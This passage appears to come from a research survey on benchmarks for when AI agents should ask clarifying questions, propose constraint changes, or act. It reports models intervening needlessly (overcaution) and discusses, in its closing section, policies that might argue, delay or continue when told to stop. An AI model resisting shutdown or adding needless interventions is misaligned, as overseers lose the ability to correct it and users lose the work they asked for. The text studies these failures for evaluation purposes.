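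Another pair of cases tests constraints. With a rent limit of 10,000 and a commute limit of 18 minutes, only Apartment 3 qualifies. If the rent limit falls to 7,000, no apartment qualifies, and learning more about preferences would not help. The agent should then propose raising either the rent limit to 10,000 or the commute limit to 52 minutes.

The main test has 4,320 tasks about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups. Acting is correct in half of them. The pair score counts a pair only if the model decides correctly in both versions, so a model that always acts scores zero.

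| Model | Correct decisions | Both decisions in a pair correct | Fully correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 32.5% |

GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on tasks where it should simply have acted. It intervened needlessly in 14 percent of those tasks but missed fewer than 1 percent of the cases that required a question or a repair. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, of which 468 were needless interventions. Both models detected that information was missing, but they more often failed to determine whether it affected the decision. Training them to express more doubt would probably lead to more needless interventions.

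The low figures for fully correct responses are mostly due to the instructions. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified all 720 tasks that needed a constraint change, but every response left out a field that the automatic checker required. When Li and colleagues gave models a smaller set of the same tasks with an explicit output format, GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct responses rose from 50.8 to 94.4 percent.

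The prompt format also changed the decisions. GPT-6 Astra's pair score rose from 85.7 to 89.2 percent with the explicit format, and to 95.2 percent when the model also had to give evidence, such as the best action under each possibility. With the same changes, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 74.1 to 81.7 and then 88.7 percent. In a separate set of pairs matched on chosen surface features, the explicit format raised GPT-6 Astra's pair score from 76.7 to 98.3 percent. Testing a policy with a single prompt format can therefore give badly misleading results, and developers should include the format they will deploy.

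A follow-up tested whether models could use an answer. Models had to ask a question or propose a repair, then choose a final action after receiving feedback. GPT-6 Astra completed 99.1 percent of 540 tasks, close to the 99.8 percent it achieved when it received the feedback directly. Most of Claude Sonnet 5's failures came before any feedback, often because it supplied an action too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrapped 501 of its 540 first responses in code formatting that the checker rejected, so its result is weak evidence of whether it can use an answer.

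The benchmark includes no penalty for asking a question. In the running example, no response is best under all five models, so the rule would require a question even if the penalty were far above 0.56. The prompts also state which preferences are unknown, so a model can pass by calculating carefully. Errors were indeed more common in allocation and matching, where the calculation is harder. The scores are good evidence about reasoning with stated uncertainty, but they don't measure whether disagreement among reward models during training affected the policy.

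### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A single confidence score can't distinguish a hard task, such as choosing among many similar shirts, from an unclear one, such as buying a shirt when the user hasn't said which colour. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) asks the model to rate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately at each step. The uncertainty score is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask the user for clarification if this score is 0.5 or higher.

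Matsnev tested this on online shopping and household tasks, running each method on about 100 tasks of each kind. Half of the tasks had details removed, and the agent saw the full goal once it asked. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of unclear tasks it asked about.

| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
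|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.756 | 0.087 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.177 | 0.455 | 0.391 | 0.678 |

Separating the scores helped in nine of ten comparisons. But when half the tasks are unclear, an agent that always asks has an F1 of 0.667, and the two-score method averaged well below that on shopping tasks and barely above it on household tasks. F1 is a poor measure here because it leaves out cases where the agent is right not to ask. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 classified 76 percent of cases correctly and almost never asked unnecessarily, yet its F1 was lower than that of an agent that always asks. On shopping tasks, it classified only 44 percent correctly, which is worse than guessing.

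The household tasks may also have been easier because of their wording. Matsnev made them unclear by changing the goal to phrases such as "put a mug somewhere", so a model could react to the word "somewhere" without considering what the user wants. Rewording the fully specified tasks to include such words would test this.

The threshold also has a large effect. When it was raised from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4 percent of unclear household tasks, down from 48 percent, but DeepSeek's F1 rose from 0.722 to 0.878. All methods were overconfident about their actions. Average task success across five benchmarks fell from 28.6 percent with one score to 27.0 percent with two. Matsnev attributes the drop to models spending their reasoning on whether the goal is clear.

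### Asking for help when conditions change

Tests on unfamiliar inputs also need a control agent that asks for help at random, as often as the tested agent does. This is because expert help can improve results regardless of when it comes, as with ReDAct's random handovers.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) showed how much this control matters, using CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it. When the agent asked for help, a second agent trained on the test levels chose the action.

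An agent that asked for help whenever it was unsure of its next action did better than one that never asked, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random did significantly better, and about as well as methods that detected unusual observations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because some came early in the level.

They then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask, to estimate an upper limit on how well asking could work. The first received the screen image, and it asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The second received only the original agent's internal features, and it asked on 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin. Such an agent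 has learned one wrong goal, running right, and is not weighing it against getting the coin, so no measure of its uncertainty about actions will reveal the mistake.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot arms. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, combines each method's scores across several penalties per request, so a method can't do well merely because it suits one penalty. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned frequency was among the strongest methods. In 10 of the 19 environments, a controller trained on the test conditions did substantially better, so the other methods missed useful information about when to ask.

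Developers often have to choose a method for deciding when an agent should ask an expert for help before they see the unfamiliar conditions the agent will face. Danesh and colleagues simulate this problem by training a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and using the original agent as its expert. Methods chosen this way outperformed the alternatives in 14 environments. However, the experts were programs with a fixed penalty for each request, whereas the availability of human experts varies.

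### Whether current models ask about unclear wishes

Results from real assistants depend heavily on whether the prompt invites questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) had models classify 1,000 questions as ambiguous or clear and, separately, answer them. Most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions, but when answering, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. GPT-6 Astra intervened needlessly, which is the opposite fault, but *Ask, Relax, or Act?* lists asking among the allowed responses, so the two results don't establish a trend.

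Newer models still have trouble when they must discover for themselves that information is missing or contradictory. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this with coding and database tasks in which such problems emerge only as the agent works. No frontier model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Some models were confident in wrong beliefs and didn't notice a problem, some detected their uncertainty but still made the error, and others asked broad, imprecise questions. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions improved its results, including in a domain it had not trained on. *AM-Bench* (2026) offers a useful design for such tests, in which each of 48 agent tasks has a complete version and six versions with ambiguous or missing information.

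In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model's questions to the user are worth asking. Their score rewards finding the user's intended meaning and subtracts points for length and useless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on factual questions, finding the right meaning 84 percent of the time and asking 1.4 questions on average. Its gain in score over answering immediately was still 56 percent smaller than a reference strategy's. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74 percent of the time but asked 4.1 questions, and its score was far below zero.

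Qwen 3.5 Flash asked more than twice as many questions when simulated users contradicted themselves, and its success rate fell from 71 to 67 percent. The answer test should therefore include vague and inconsistent replies as well as clear, consistent ones.

Training can make a model better at telling clear requests from unclear ones. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 36-billion-parameter model for completing tasks, asking questions that were easy to answer and respecting users' preferences about how it interacted with them. After training, the model asked questions on 100 percent of vague coding prompts, up from 50 percent, and on 85 percent of vague research prompts, up from 51 percent. It still asked on only a small share of precise prompts. It also got better at following eight kinds of preference that were not in its training,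 such as a required reply format.

These ask rates don't show that the model takes the stakes into account, because it asks about every vague coding prompt. In a study with 33 programmers, it asked questions in 98 percent of sessions. Participants said the number of questions was about right in 79 percent of them, but some complained that the questions were excessive or generic. Raising the penalty for asking would show whether the model can tell useful questions from the others.

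### Correction and shutdown

Passing all these tests would be good evidence that disagreement about what people want affects a policy's choices, at least in the kinds of cases tested. It would not show that the policy accepts correction, because in every test the policy decides whether to consult someone. A correction usually comes from someone the policy didn't ask, often because it was confident and wrong.

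A policy can even pass the test for reasons that give it less reason to accept correction. It should act without asking when all the reward models agree, even if they share an error. It then has no more reason to let a person stop it than a robot in the off-switch game that is certain of the reward. A policy that has learned to ask less when interruptions are disruptive might also treat a shutdown as a very disruptive interruption. The apartment and scheduling tasks in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* would not reveal either problem, because no one tells the model to stop.

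Developers can test whether a policy's deference depends on reward uncertainty by adding an instruction to stop to each version of a matched case. If the policy complies when the reward models disagree but argues, delays or continues when they agree, its deference depends on that uncertainty and will fail when the uncertainty estimate is wrong. If it complies in both versions, something else is causing the compliance, such as training to obey stop instructions. Such a policy might be easy to shut down even if it fails every earlier test.
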